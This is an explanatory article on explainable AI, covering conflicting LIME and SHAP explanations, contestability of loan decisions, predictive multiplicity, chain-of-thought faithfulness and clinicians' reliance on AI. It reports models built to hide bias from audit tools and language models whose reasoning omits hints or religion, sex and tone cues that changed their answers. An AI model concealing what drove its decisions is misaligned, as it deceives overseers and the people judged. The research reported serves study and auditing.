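For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-one of them had often seen two methods explain the same prediction differently. One had seen a bankruptcy count toward a loan refusal in one explanation and against the refusal in another.

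The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave rankings that tended to run in opposite directions for some defendants. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favorite method, or admitted they had no way to choose.

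Later studies found similar conflicts in credit models. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features overall. But LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owns a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. *XALIGN* (2026) used German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, and found that the methods sometimes disagreed about whether a feature counted for or against a person.

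The way a developer prepares the data can also affect the explanation. For Ann, the hypothetical applicant, age seemed less important once the vendor had grouped ages into ranges. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured this kind of effect while allowing for random variation between runs of SHAP and LIME. Grouping numbers into ranges changed the model's prediction in only 0.8% to 5.8% of cases, but it materially changed the SHAP explanation in a large majority of cases.

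Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many methods disagree because they calculate different quantities. For example, they may compare the applicant with different reference cases, as the two sets of Shapley values in the loan example did.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that two explanation methods can agree without either being faithful to the model, for instance, if both rely on the same unrealistic test cases. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree more often. This would spare practitioners from having to choose between conflicting explanations, but it would not by itself make the explanations true.

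### Harmless explanations for a biased model

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that a developer can build a biased model for which both methods produce harmless-looking explanations. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered copies of a case, and many of these copies describe people who could not exist. A model that recognizes the copies can treat them fairly while discriminating against real applicants.

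A company can also hide bias by "fairwashing", which means showing an auditor a simpler stand-in model that looks fair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, concludes that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair. If this is right, a bank accused of discrimination cannot clear itself by producing a list of innocent-looking features. An auditor would have to compare results across groups or examine the model itself. An explanation that reveals the use of race is still a good reason to investigate.

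### What an explanation rules out

Manipulation requires a dishonest developer. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, revised in November 2026, Günther and colleagues ask what a reader can learn from an explanation when the developer is honest and the software makes no errors. They compare the models that could have produced the decision with those that could have produced both the decision and the explanation.

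The loan example is small enough to count the possible models. Suppose the applicant knows only that the lender considers whether her income is high or low and whether she has missed a payment. A model based on these two facts either approves or refuses each of four types of applicant.

1. Before the decision, 16 different models are possible.
2. The lender refuses her, so the model must refuse people with a low income and a missed payment. Eight models remain.
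3. The lender adds that it would have approved her with a high income. Four models remain.

The explanation has halved the possibilities, so she has learned something about how the lender treats other people. In general terms, the two sets are

*F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }*

*F_explain = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) and E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀) }*

*F* contains every model the reader considers possible, *f* is the real one, *x₀* is the applicant and *E* is the explanation. If a case has several valid explanations, as with counterfactuals, the second set contains every model for which the given explanation would be true.

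An explanation can rule out some models and still be useless. A decision tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An applicant who learns that her gradient is zero can rule out trees with a step exactly at her income, but she learns nothing about any other income. Günther and colleagues therefore set a stricter test, which uses a random sample of other people. An explanation is informative if it has some chance of excluding a pattern of results for that sample that the decision alone left possible.

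Now suppose that the lender records income to the cent and that its model can be arbitrarily complex. The lender tells the applicant that an income of $45,000 would have been enough. This establishes the result only at exactly $45,000, and the model might still refuse someone who earns $45,001. A random sample of other applicants would almost certainly include nobody who matched the counterfactual exactly, so the explanation fails the test. The paper proves similar results for four kinds of explanation.

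| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function | The gradient's size and rate of change have known limits |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor | A decision tree of any depth, when the rule has exceptions | The depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The depth has a known limit, or no smaller change would have worked |

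Exact Shapley values depend on the model's average output and on its output for people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can treat everyone else in any way without changing those values. If an anchor always holds, a reader can know the result for everyone who fits its rule. If it holds 95% of the time, the exceptions could be anywhere among those people, so the reader can't be certain about any one of them.

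A counterfactual becomes informative if the lender can guarantee that it is the closest one. That would mean the lender also refuses anyone who resembles the applicant more closely than the counterfactual does. Most software can't guarantee this, because it searches for a nearby change and may miss a closer one.

The result for SHAP holds even for additive models, which are interpretable and have a separate curve for each input. SHAP correctly reports how many points an applicant's income contributed compared with the average. But if the curve can jump anywhere, the applicant can't tell from those points how a slightly different income would score. The lender can solve this by publishing the curve. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more of them does not solve the problem.

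These proofs concern what a reader can conclude with certainty. Someone who has seen a thousand explanations may still guess well, and the paper leaves that question to future research. The theorems apply only to tabular data and assume inputs that vary continuously, so they don't directly cover a yes-or-no input such as a missed payment. But their test is lenient, since an explanation passes if it reveals anything at all about other cases.

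Along with the explanation, a lender should send a fact about the model, such as a range of ages and balances within which it would approve the applicant. The 32-year-old who learned that a balance of $14,000 would have secured her loan also needed to know how long that would remain true.

### Recourse and contestability

A borrower who believes that a refusal was wrong needs a way to contest it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contestability, which starts from the possibility that a decision is mistaken, from recourse, which takes the decision as correct.

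People easily confuse three decisions about a loan application. The first is the decision the lender would make if it knew whether the applicant would repay. The second is the decision her true data justify, given how much risk the lender accepts. If *p(x)* is the real probability that someone with her data repays and *τ* is the lender's threshold, the lender should approve her when *p(x)* > *τ*. The third is the decision the lender actually makes, using an estimated probability and whatever data it has on file. An applicant can challenge the actual decision by showing that it differs from either of the others.

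| Level, strongest first | What the person can show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision gets the facts wrong, such as refusing someone who would repay | Neglected facts |
| Epistemic contestability | The person's true data did not justify the decision | Wrong input data, predictive multiplicity |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about this person or someone similar | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with common sense |
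| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for this person or someone similar | A LIME explanation that conflicts with common sense |

Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate the lower levels with a decision tree they trained on the German Credit data. The tree rejected an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight, which implies that asking for more money made the applicant look like a safer borrower. Most people would take this as proof that the refusal was wrong.

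It proves only that the model is wrong about at least one of the two loans. Perhaps the lender should have approved the smaller loan, or refused the larger one too. Suppose a lender wants to approve anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, but its model gives everyone below 50% an estimate twice their true chance. An applicant with a 20% chance gets an estimate of 40% and is refused. A nearly identical applicant with a 26% chance gets an estimate of 52% and is approved. The refused applicant can fairly complain that the two cases are nearly the same, but the lender's mistake was approving the other applicant.

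Common sense can also mislead. A lender may have good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. A very high income may come from unstable self-employment.

The tree in the German example, which Freiesleben and colleagues let grow without limit, was right only 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. A lender that tested its model properly would probably not use it. The argument doesn't depend on this example, though, because almost every model makes some mistakes, and showing that a model makes mistakes will not get a particular person a loan.

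### Equally accurate models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify, by the lender's own standards, reversing a decision. One is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when equally accurate models disagree about a person. It arises because developers make many choices that they could reasonably have made differently, such as which past cases to include, which settings to use and where to start a random process.

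Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, measure this for one person with a conflict ratio:

*c(x) = min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀)*

Here *n₁* is the number of comparably accurate models that would approve the person, and *n₀* is the number that would refuse. The ratio is 0 if the models all agree and 0.5 if they are evenly split. A lender can calculate it for a new applicant without knowing whether she will repay.

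To obtain the models, the lender first finds the most accurate one it can. It then trains many others on random samples of its past cases, with varied settings, and keeps those that are nearly as accurate. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested this on invented data in which half the cases were impossible to predict. Changing only the settings missed much of the conflict, but training just 200 models on random samples of the data approximated it well.

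The result depends on what counts as "nearly as accurate". In an experiment on US employment data, the best model was right about 78% of the time, and the researchers kept any model within ten percentage points of that. A lender could reasonably object that a model with 68% accuracy is much worse than one with 78%. A stricter limit might remove some of the conflict.

Suppose 100 models are equally good, and 60 would refuse the applicant while 40 would approve her. If she deserves the loan, 60 of the models are wrong, and if she doesn't, 40 are, so a model chosen at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the conflict ratio estimates this minimum, provided the lender's data about her is correct. They argue that it gives her a meaningful basis for a challenge unless the lender has a good reason to prefer its own model.

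This 60–40 split is good evidence that a person should look at her application again, but a weaker reason to approve it, because it does not show that the refusal was wrong. A ratio of zero does not prove that a decision was correct either, because a hundred models trained on the same pneumonia records could all wrongly learn that asthma lowers the risk of death.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, suggest that similarly accurate models may sometimes disagree less than critics fear. They studied RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will return to prison after release. Using records of more than 17,500 releases, they built many interpretable models with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups. The models' weights varied, but their predictions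 agreed substantially more often than in the theoretical worst case.

Where the models disagreed, Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk level that any model assigns. Nobody would then get a higher level because of an arbitrary choice of model. But some people who will reoffend would also get a lower level, and outside auditors had already found that RisCanvi missed many of them. A bank that followed the same policy would approve anyone whom at least one good model approved, and would have more unpaid loans.

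The conflict also affects some people more than others. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites research showing that predictions vary most near the dividing line between approval and refusal, and that this disproportionately affects members of minority groups. It is less clear how much this variation affects final decisions when people make them. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), researchers have rarely tested whether differences between models affect the decisions of the officials who use them.

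### Wrong data

A mistake in the lender's data can be much stronger evidence that a decision was wrong. The refused applicant in the loan example scored 40 because the lender's records showed a low income and a missed payment. If the missed payment was a recording error, she should have been scored as a low-income applicant who has never missed a payment. Her score would then be 70, which is above the threshold of 50, so the refusal was wrong.

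A loan applicant who was refused because of incorrect data can challenge the decision without criticizing the model. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the model is right and the corrected data would produce a different decision, then the original decision was wrong, so the lender would have to doubt its own model to reject her claim.

An error shows that the decision was wrong only if correcting it changes the result. If she proved instead that the lender had understated her income by $2,000, but the true figure still counted as low, her score would stay at 40 and the error would be no reason to reverse the refusal.

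Shapley values don't predict what a model would do with corrected data, so feature attributions are a poor way to find out which errors matter. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that lenders show people the data they used and let them test a limited number of alternative inputs. Chris Robinson, whom a screening program confused with a younger man of the same name, would have recognized the problem as soon as he saw a Texas conviction in the data.

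### Facts the model never considered

The data may be correct but incomplete. Suppose the applicant did miss a payment and does have a low income, but has just signed a contract for a much better-paid job. The model has no input for future jobs. The refusal may be reasonable given the model's inputs, but not once the lender has seen the contract.

Mary Louis made this kind of argument with her references and her housing voucher. A student accused of using AI does the same by showing early drafts of the essay.

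Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who uses additional evidence perfectly will make no more mistakes on average than one who ignores it. Real loan officers don't use evidence perfectly, and may give too much weight to a moving letter or believe applicants who are good at presenting their case. The lender also has no formula for the effect of a job contract, so the applicant has to argue for its importance and someone has to judge the argument. Such evidence is often the closest anyone can get to showing that the applicant would have repaid, since nobody can observe that in advance.

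Providing all three kinds of evidence would cost lenders money, because they would have to train extra models, answer questions about hypothetical inputs and read what people send in. It might also reveal business secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest a decision means little without such evidence, and they think European law may already grant access to it. They add that if a lender can't support challenges properly, perhaps it should not automate the decision. The cheapest measure is to show people the data on file, which would help even on its own.

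### Can a counterfactual support a challenge?

Huang and Grote (August 2026) are somewhat more hopeful about explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to trigger a review, and require only the latter. By that standard, the German applicant whom the model would have approved for a larger loan may have grounds for a review. The conflict doesn't prove the refusal was wrong, but it might persuade the lender to check.

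Their best example is discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview," that alone may be enough to demand that the employer withdraw the decision. The applicant doesn't need to know how the model treats anyone else, so the uninformativeness theorems don't prevent this challenge. The woman who sent iTutorGroup the same application with two birth dates had evidence of this kind. Freiesleben and colleagues would not necessarily disagree, because they deliberately leave ethical objections out of their analysis.

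In other cases, a counterfactual is not enough to show that a decision was wrong. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for service jobs that required a personality test, and his rejection led to a discrimination lawsuit. An explanation that he would have got an interview with a better test result would show that the test mattered. He would still have to establish that his illness caused the poor result and had little to do with the work.

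An employer can also choose which counterfactual to disclose. It could tell a rejected applicant that he would have been hired with another year of experience, without disclosing that the model would also have accepted him if he were white. If a model accepts only white men, changing only a Black woman's race or only her sex would not reveal the discrimination, because the result changes only when both do. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since three yes-or-no characteristics give seven combinations to change and ten give 1,023.

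Huang and Grote agree that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find wrong data. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. Aisha could discover the error from a counterfactual if it happened to name a ratio that she already met. But the bank might instead tell her about some other change that would have got her the mortgage, and she would never learn that the records were wrong. It would be easier for the bank to ask her whether they were correct.

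They propose letting people put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. Behm could then have asked separately about the personality test and about race. The number of questions would need a limit, since someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Freiesleben and colleagues similarly recommend testing alternative inputs, and in both proposals the applicant decides what to ask.

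### Explanations as debugging tools

Post-hoc explanations can still help developers. Günther and colleagues say that they can be a useful heuristic for exploring data and finding faults, where an occasional misleading explanation may do little harm. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* likewise treats them as signals to use alongside other tests.

Developers can also check an explanation against the model and the data, but a rejected loan applicant who sees that "length of employment" counted against her can't do the same.

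An explanation may not be the quickest way to find a fault, even for developers. Huang and Grote cite researchers who regard explanations as a sanity check and prefer to clean the data more carefully or detect cases unlike the model's training data.

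## Can chatbots explain their own answers?

A lender that uses a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, can ask the model to explain a recommendation instead of using LIME or SHAP. The reply will probably be fluent and refer to details of the applicant's case. But a language model writes everything, including explanations, by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. If a loan officer asks why it recommended refusing a loan, its reply is a new output based on the application, the recommendation and the question. This process doesn't guarantee that the reply describes the calculations behind the recommendation.

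*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, traced what happened inside one of the company's models when it added 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of calculating.

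The schoolbook method does give 95, so nobody could have told from the explanation that it was false. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models may also make up claims about their mental states, because their training data includes examples of introspection that they can imitate.

### Reasons written before and after the answer

The model that added 36 and 59 gave its reasons after the answer, so they could not have affected it. Many newer models, called reasoning models, write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, known as a chain of thought, becomes part of the input for the answer. If a model writes that a borrower's repayments would take up 45% of her income, that figure can affect whether it recommends the loan.

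Researchers can test for this effect by editing the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier work in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes. These edits changed the answers much more on some tasks than on others.

A chatbot's written reasoning can affect its answer and still leave out other things that affected it. Users may also not see all of that reasoning. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary instead of the full text.

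### Testing with hints

Nobody has a record of a model's true reasons to compare with its stated ones, so researchers supply a reason themselves. Young's experiment had four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the answer in the hint.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

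If the hint changes 100 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 70 of those cases, the faithfulness rate is 70%.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. By Young's account, they found that an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or a pattern in the position of the correct answers, could influence models that never mentioned it in their reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models. When hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

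Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. The rates also varied widely with the type of hint.

| What the hint claimed | How often the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
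| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% |

In a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%. A person who reads only the final answer may therefore miss an influence that the model mentioned in its reasoning.

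*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports tests on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. All of them sometimes switched to a wrong answer after seeing a hint. The GPT-5.6 models switched relatively often and rarely mentioned the hint. However, these models and several other recent ones reveal only a summary of their reasoning, so the full reasoning may have mentioned the hint even when the summary doesn't.

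The percentages also depend on how researchers judge an acknowledgment. The tests on 30 models used another AI model as the judge, and a newer one rated DeepSeek-R1 far more faithful than an older one did on the same texts. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen's team found, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit.

The two judges disagreed, for example, about an exam question in which a mentally competent 87-year-old refuses insulin, knowing she will die without it. The hint, a piece of grading code, pointed to asking a court to appoint a guardian. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the woman seemed able to make her own decisions and that offering insulin while letting her refuse it seemed straightforward, but it chose guardianship anyway. The more recent judge classified this reasoning as faithful, while the older one did not. Whichever judge was right, a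 doctor reading the reasoning could see that much of it supported a different answer.

### Influences from emails and files

Exam hints are artificial, but an AI assistant can also pick up cues from a user's emails or notes. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as one about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They also either told the models the user's outlook or gave them raw material, such as emails, from which to infer it.

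About half the answers the researchers analyzed followed the user's preference. For every model, the reasoning was less likely to include a decision to tailor the answer when the model had to infer the preference, or when the information came through a software tool instead of the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help.

Suppose a benefits caseworker's old emails show that she suspects a claimant of fraud, and she asks an assistant with access to them whether the claimant's documents are in order. The assistant might lean toward her suspicion but cite only the documents, and she would think she had an independent opinion. Gema and colleagues did not test benefit claims, so this is a plausible risk, not a documented harm.

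### Unmentioned reasons in lending and hiring

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden influences in simulated decisions about loans, job interviews and university admissions. They used AI to suggest details that might matter and to write two versions of each application that differed in one such detail. They then checked whether the decision changed and whether the reasoning cited the detail. They counted a detail as an unmentioned influence if it had a statistically significant effect but the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

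Two loan applications given to Claude Sonnet 4 differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, writing that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income. It approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When its decision differed within a pair, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

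A real applicant who received the first explanation might spend months paying off debt. The explanation would be accurate about her finances and sound like an ordinary reason for refusal, so she would have little cause to suspect that religion had changed the decision. To find out, someone would have to submit both versions, as the iTutorGroup applicant did with two birth dates.

In each of the loan and hiring tests, five of the seven models favored women, usually without citing sex as a reason. Two of Google's Gemma models approved loan applications more often when they were written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Someone who writes informally could lose a loan for that reason and never be told. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race and sex much more often than the other models, which makes their influence easier to notice but doesn't remove it.

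These effects are small, and some of the edits may have changed more than the intended detail. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic influence, whether or not it is unfair. The results show that a lender cannot rule out discrimination by reading a model's reasoning, but they don't show how many people have lost a loan or a university place this way, because the loan and admissions applications were synthetic.

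### When written reasoning is informative

Leaving out an influence is different from giving a false reason. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning, since any readable account must omit much of what a model calculates. Using multi-step questions, they found that in some models, more than half of the reasoning texts that failed a hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that reasoning that omits a hint is often more than a justification invented afterward.

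Written reasoning is likely to be most informative when a model can't do the task without it. Arcuschin and colleagues cite research that makes this argument for complex tasks, though they add that the text may still omit something. A model calculating a borrower's average income from a year of bank transactions may need to write down intermediate totals, which a loan officer can check. But a sentence about religion could change a close decision without the model writing anything about it.

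Even incomplete reasoning can reveal errors in the data, such as an understated income. But if an applicant suspects discrimination, the reasoning may leave out the influence she needs to know about.

### Tracing a model's internal steps

Researchers may find what a model's written reasoning leaves out by tracing its internal calculations. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude did calculate an intermediate step when it worked out the square root of 0.64. When it gave the cosine of a large number, its explanation sometimes included a calculation that the researchers found no trace of inside the model. But their method captured only a fraction of what the model computed. Interpreting the results took people a few hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a loan application with a year of transactions would be far longer.

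Newer methods produce results that are easier to read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a way to list words linked to patterns that are active inside Claude, including words it hasn't written. When the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared on the list. The researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6, which shows that the model had used it.

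The same research provides some evidence that Claude can report on its internal states. Claude silently chose a sport, and the researchers replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby". When they asked which sport it had chosen, it answered rugby. But the patterns Claude can report on in this way make up less than a tenth of its internal activity, so its ability to name a sport is weak evidence that it can explain a loan decision.

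Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that turns a language model's internal activity into sentences. One copy of the model describes the activity in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. In one test, researchers trained a hidden motivation into a model. Auditors discovered it 12% to 15% of the time with this method and less than 3% of the time without it. However, the descriptions are also AI outputs and sometimes contain invented details, so Anthropic looks for confirmation from other methods before fully trusting them.

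An ordinary user can't use these tools on a commercial chatbot, because they require access to the model's internal activity. For now, they are mainly useful to developers and auditors. A lender could more easily check an explanation by changing one detail of an application and running it again. The lender would need to run each version several times, since language models can give different answers to the same question.

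### Do fluent reasons make people accept wrong answers?

Palod and colleagues gave 125 high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong, and asked them to judge whether each answer was correct. The researchers chose problems that most participants would not be able to solve, so that they would have to rely on what the AI had written.

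| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and a justification written afterward | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and justifications persuade people without informing them, but their figures support a milder conclusion. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more correct answers and no more wrong ones. The justification raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points, but that difference is too small to rely on with 25 people in each group. People who saw arguments on both sides were the least likely to accept wrong answers, though that result also needs confirming in a larger study.

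The participants were poor judges of which text described the AI's reasoning. A different model had written the justification after seeing the answer, but participants rated it as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached that answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether explanations help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. People who saw a model's explanations recovered from 47.5% of its mistakes, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only its answers. But in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more without making their decisions more accurate.

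The difference may depend partly on whether people can check what they read. An LSAT question contains most of the information needed to answer it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gave people a fact-checking task with two passages of evidence for each claim, and 64% of participants opened both every time. Explanations did not increase over-reliance, and people often used the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. A patient reading a chatbot's medical advice may have no such evidence to check it against.

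## Do explanations help people make better decisions with AI?

A doctor can usually check an AI's answer against more evidence than a patient can, including the scan itself and the patient's history. An explanation could help the doctor, or any other operator, tell when to follow the AI and when to overrule it. To test this, researchers have to compare people who see the AI's answer and an explanation with people who see only the answer. If the comparison group worked without the AI, researchers might credit the explanation with an improvement that came from the answer.

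### Neurosurgeons and dermatologists

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, to decide from MRI scans whether patients had a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of brain tumor, or a lower-grade tumor. For each of 25 scans, the surgeons gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. Finally, they saw a heat map of the areas that had most affected the AI's output and could change their answer again. The researchers had compared 16 ways of producing the map and used the most faithful one.

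On average, the surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% with both the answer and the heat map. The last increase could be due to chance. The AI was right about 22 of the 25 scans, or 88%, and the surgeons improved mainly by agreeing with it more often. To do much better, they would have had to notice the three scans it got wrong. The heat map did little to help them do this because it showed which areas mattered but not why those areas suggested a particular grade.

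Explanations did improve dermatologists' accuracy in an experiment reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained their model to recognize the features dermatologists use to distinguish a melanoma from a harmless mole. Its explanations named one of these features and marked where it was in the image. 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images with the AI's answers, and later diagnosed the same images with explanations added.

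The dermatologists' average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But only 34 of them improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Each image counted for 6.25 percentage points, so the average gain was less than half an image per doctor, and some of those who got worse may have misjudged only one more mole. In a subgroup of 25 who used dedicated eye-tracking equipment, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

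The explanations always came in the second round, so part of the gain could be due to practice. Chanda and colleagues think this is unlikely, citing research which found that doctors are poor at recognizing medical images they have seen before.

### When the AI is wrong

An explanation can raise average accuracy and still make people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI chooses between two possible diagnoses for each of 100 patients and is right about 90 of them. Doctors who see only its answers accept 72 of the 90 correct ones and reject 5 of the 10 wrong ones, so they get 77 right. With persuasive explanations, they accept 81 of the correct answers but reject only 2 of the wrong ones. They get 83 right, but the number of patients misdiagnosed because their doctor followed the AI rises from 5 to 8.

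To measure over-reliance, researchers give people some wrong answers on purpose. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms with suggested scores on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from an AI. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), the radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among the most experienced.

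Dratsch's team did not test whether explanations would have helped. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations in another 2023 experiment, in which 457 hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and diagnosed its cause. Each clinician saw some answers from a sound model and some from a deliberately biased one, which might diagnose pneumonia because a patient was 80 or older. Randomly chosen clinicians also saw explanations in the form of heat maps on chest X-rays.

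| What clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Sound model's answer | +2.9 percentage points |
| Sound model's answer and explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model's answer | −11.3 points |
| Biased model's answer and explanation | −9.1 points |

The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. The heat maps could have shown clinicians that the biased model was relying on irrelevant parts of the X-ray, but they mostly did not protect clinicians from the model's mistakes.

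*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna et al., 2026) describes several similar results. In an experiment with 92 radiologists, heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without added figures. In a 2025 test that included deliberately misclassified cases, ten clinicians followed an AI 86% of the time. Another 2025 experiment gave 28 clinicians progressively more detailed explanations of an AI's breast cancer diagnoses, and their accuracy fell.

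Doctors can also become more confident without learning anything new about the patient. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology residents why they had changed their assessments after seeing an AI's output. They sometimes changed a score because the AI's output showed them something they had missed, but when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

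The opposite mistake is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. An explanation can help by persuading doctors to accept a correct answer, but it may also persuade them to accept a wrong one.

### Faulty explanations for insulin doses

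*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the explanation is wrong but the AI's recommendation stays the same. Eight clinicians first chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients, and the researchers compared their choices with those of three specialists.

| What clinicians saw | Average error in dose | Confidence (out of 10) |
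|---|---|---|
| Patient's records only | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| Records and AI's dose | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
| Records, AI's dose and explanation | 0.89 units | 8.49 |

Adding the explanation reduced error from 1.01 to 0.89 units, but this reduction was not statistically significant. The improvement over working alone was statistically significant and came mainly from the four junior clinicians.

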